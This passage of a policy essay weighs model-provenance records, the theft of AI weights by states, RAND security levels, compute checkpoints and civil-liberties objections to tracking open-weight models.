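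Requiring a full record from every uploader would be a mistake. At ten minutes each, records for the 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would take more than 500,000 hours, and people with something to hide would account for very few of those hours. Software can fill in the parent model's hash for every uploader, and the repository can ask the uploader for more information when the parent is on its list.

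Even an accurate record would identify the model but not the person using it. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee describe attacks on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. They cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks could not identify the attacker from a record of the model's descent.

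### Theft by a state

A state that steals weights won't file anything, and the developer can report only a theft it notices. The developer may not notice, because copying leaves its own files in place and every count correct. The state can run its copy in its own data centres for years without showing it to anyone.

Evidence of the theft would have to come from the security around the weights, such as unusual traffic or someone opening a decoy file. A watermark would help only if the stolen copy surfaced. The transfer record would be more useful before the theft, because it would give the developer a reason to keep fewer copies. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the rest of the company's security is comprehensive.

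Suppose each storage site has a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year, independent of the others. With three sites, the chance of losing the weights is about 3 per cent. With thirty, it is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or 26 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and in practice a thief would look for the worst-guarded site, so an inventory that reveals a forgotten copy could be worth more than this average suggests.

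Protection against the most capable states would be very expensive. At RAND's level 5, a company would store all weights not in production use on a completely isolated network, behind eight independent layers of security. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a more limited design that companies could build with proven technology, including hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The design's restrictions on connections, software and physical access rule out many ordinary uses, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

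Laboratories have been cautious about promising this much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, names two AI capabilities that would probably require security close to RAND's level 4 across the whole industry: replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and automating or greatly accelerating the work of large research teams. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.

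Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It plans to maintain or improve its existing security and, at the research-automation threshold, to work on much stronger defences and keep central logs of all critical development activities. Those logs could easily support an inventory of copies. The argument about competitors is reasonable for security that would slow a company down for months, but it is a poor reason not to list where the weights are, because keeping a list takes little effort.

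A state may not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. A state could then use it to train its own model, and a record of the original developer's weights would show nothing unusual.

### Computing power as a checkpoint

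Unlike waste, stolen weights can be moved without a lorry, but the model still needs hardware to run on. An Nvidia B300 chip has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights alone need six chips, and an operator would normally use a server with eight. Very few people own such a server, so most would have to rent one from a business that could ask who they were and what they wanted to run.

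Chips also obey the sum that fails for weights, which is why the withdrawn American export rule could require regular counts of them.

Checks on customers would catch large users more easily than small ones. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, ten million tokens would cost under $50. That might be plenty for one person planning an attack, who would look like thousands of other customers. A business selling access to a stolen model would need far more computing power and would be much easier to notice. A state with its own data centres could avoid the checks altogether.

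The host may also be unable to see which model a customer is running. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, in which data stay encrypted in memory while the chip uses them, so that data-centre staff can't copy the weights. The same protection would hide a stolen model from the host. The hardware could report a hash of the files it had loaded, and the host could check it against a list of restricted models. That would catch an exact copy, but a thief could avoid detection by changing a single weight.

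The hardware requirement will weaken as models shrink. A version of Kimi K3 at two and a half bits per weight would fit on four B300 chips instead of six. A stolen file can be quantised only so far before the model is too damaged, but that limit doesn't apply to a new, smaller model with the same abilities.

Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would have to halve about six times to fit into the 24 gigabytes of a high-end gaming card (1,560 ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 24). That would take six years if developers halved the memory needed for a given level of ability every year, or two years if they halved it every four months. Both rates are assumptions, but they suggest that the checkpoint is temporary for any given level of ability. Governments would have to keep deciding which models still justified a check, and a fixed threshold would soon cover either too few dangerous models or too many harmless ones.

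Keeping weights secret may gain even less time. According to the House chairmen's foreword, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That American model had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Once such weights are public, the need for a powerful server may be the only obstacle left that a government can use.

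### Objections from open-model developers and civil liberties groups

In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and IBM among the signatories. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

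A transfer record is much milder than a ban, but open-model developers have reason to worry about it. A student who fine-tunes a model at the weekend can't hire someone to file forms, as a large laboratory can. A registration requirement could also turn into a requirement to ask permission. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the weights immediately, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA argued that open weights let small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals build on earlier work.

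The burden can be kept small if people who release or modify open weights have to state only the parent model and the file hashes, which software can supply. The fear that the record will become a permission requirement is harder to address, because no one can guarantee how a later government will use it. A law could at least say that naming a parent never triggers a restriction by itself, which would also encourage honest entries.

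In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against American export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software online. Requiring a licence to publish model weights would invite the same challenge. A list of everyone who downloads a model could also show a government what journalists or dissidents were working on. Some researchers may need anonymity to publish an altered model that exposes a powerful company's mistakes.

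These are good reasons not to record downloads of open weights, and a download list would be of little use once people started sharing copies. Uploaders could sign with a lasting pseudonym, which would let others link models from the same uploader without learning the uploader's name. This would protect dishonest uploaders as well as honest researchers, but dishonest uploaders would be unlikely to give their real names anyway.

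Customer checks by hosts are harder to justify given the loss of privacy, because they would apply to many innocent people and catch few careful criminals. They seem justified only for customers who rent enough computing power to serve a dangerous model to many others, and only if there is a limit on how long the host keeps the data.

Governments should also keep the record of a model's descent separate from the record of who holds its weights. McKernon and colleagues want their registry to be confidential where necessary, and a list of the places that store closed weights needs that protection. But the identity of a publicly released model's parent should be public, because the developers who build on that model next have the greatest need to know it.
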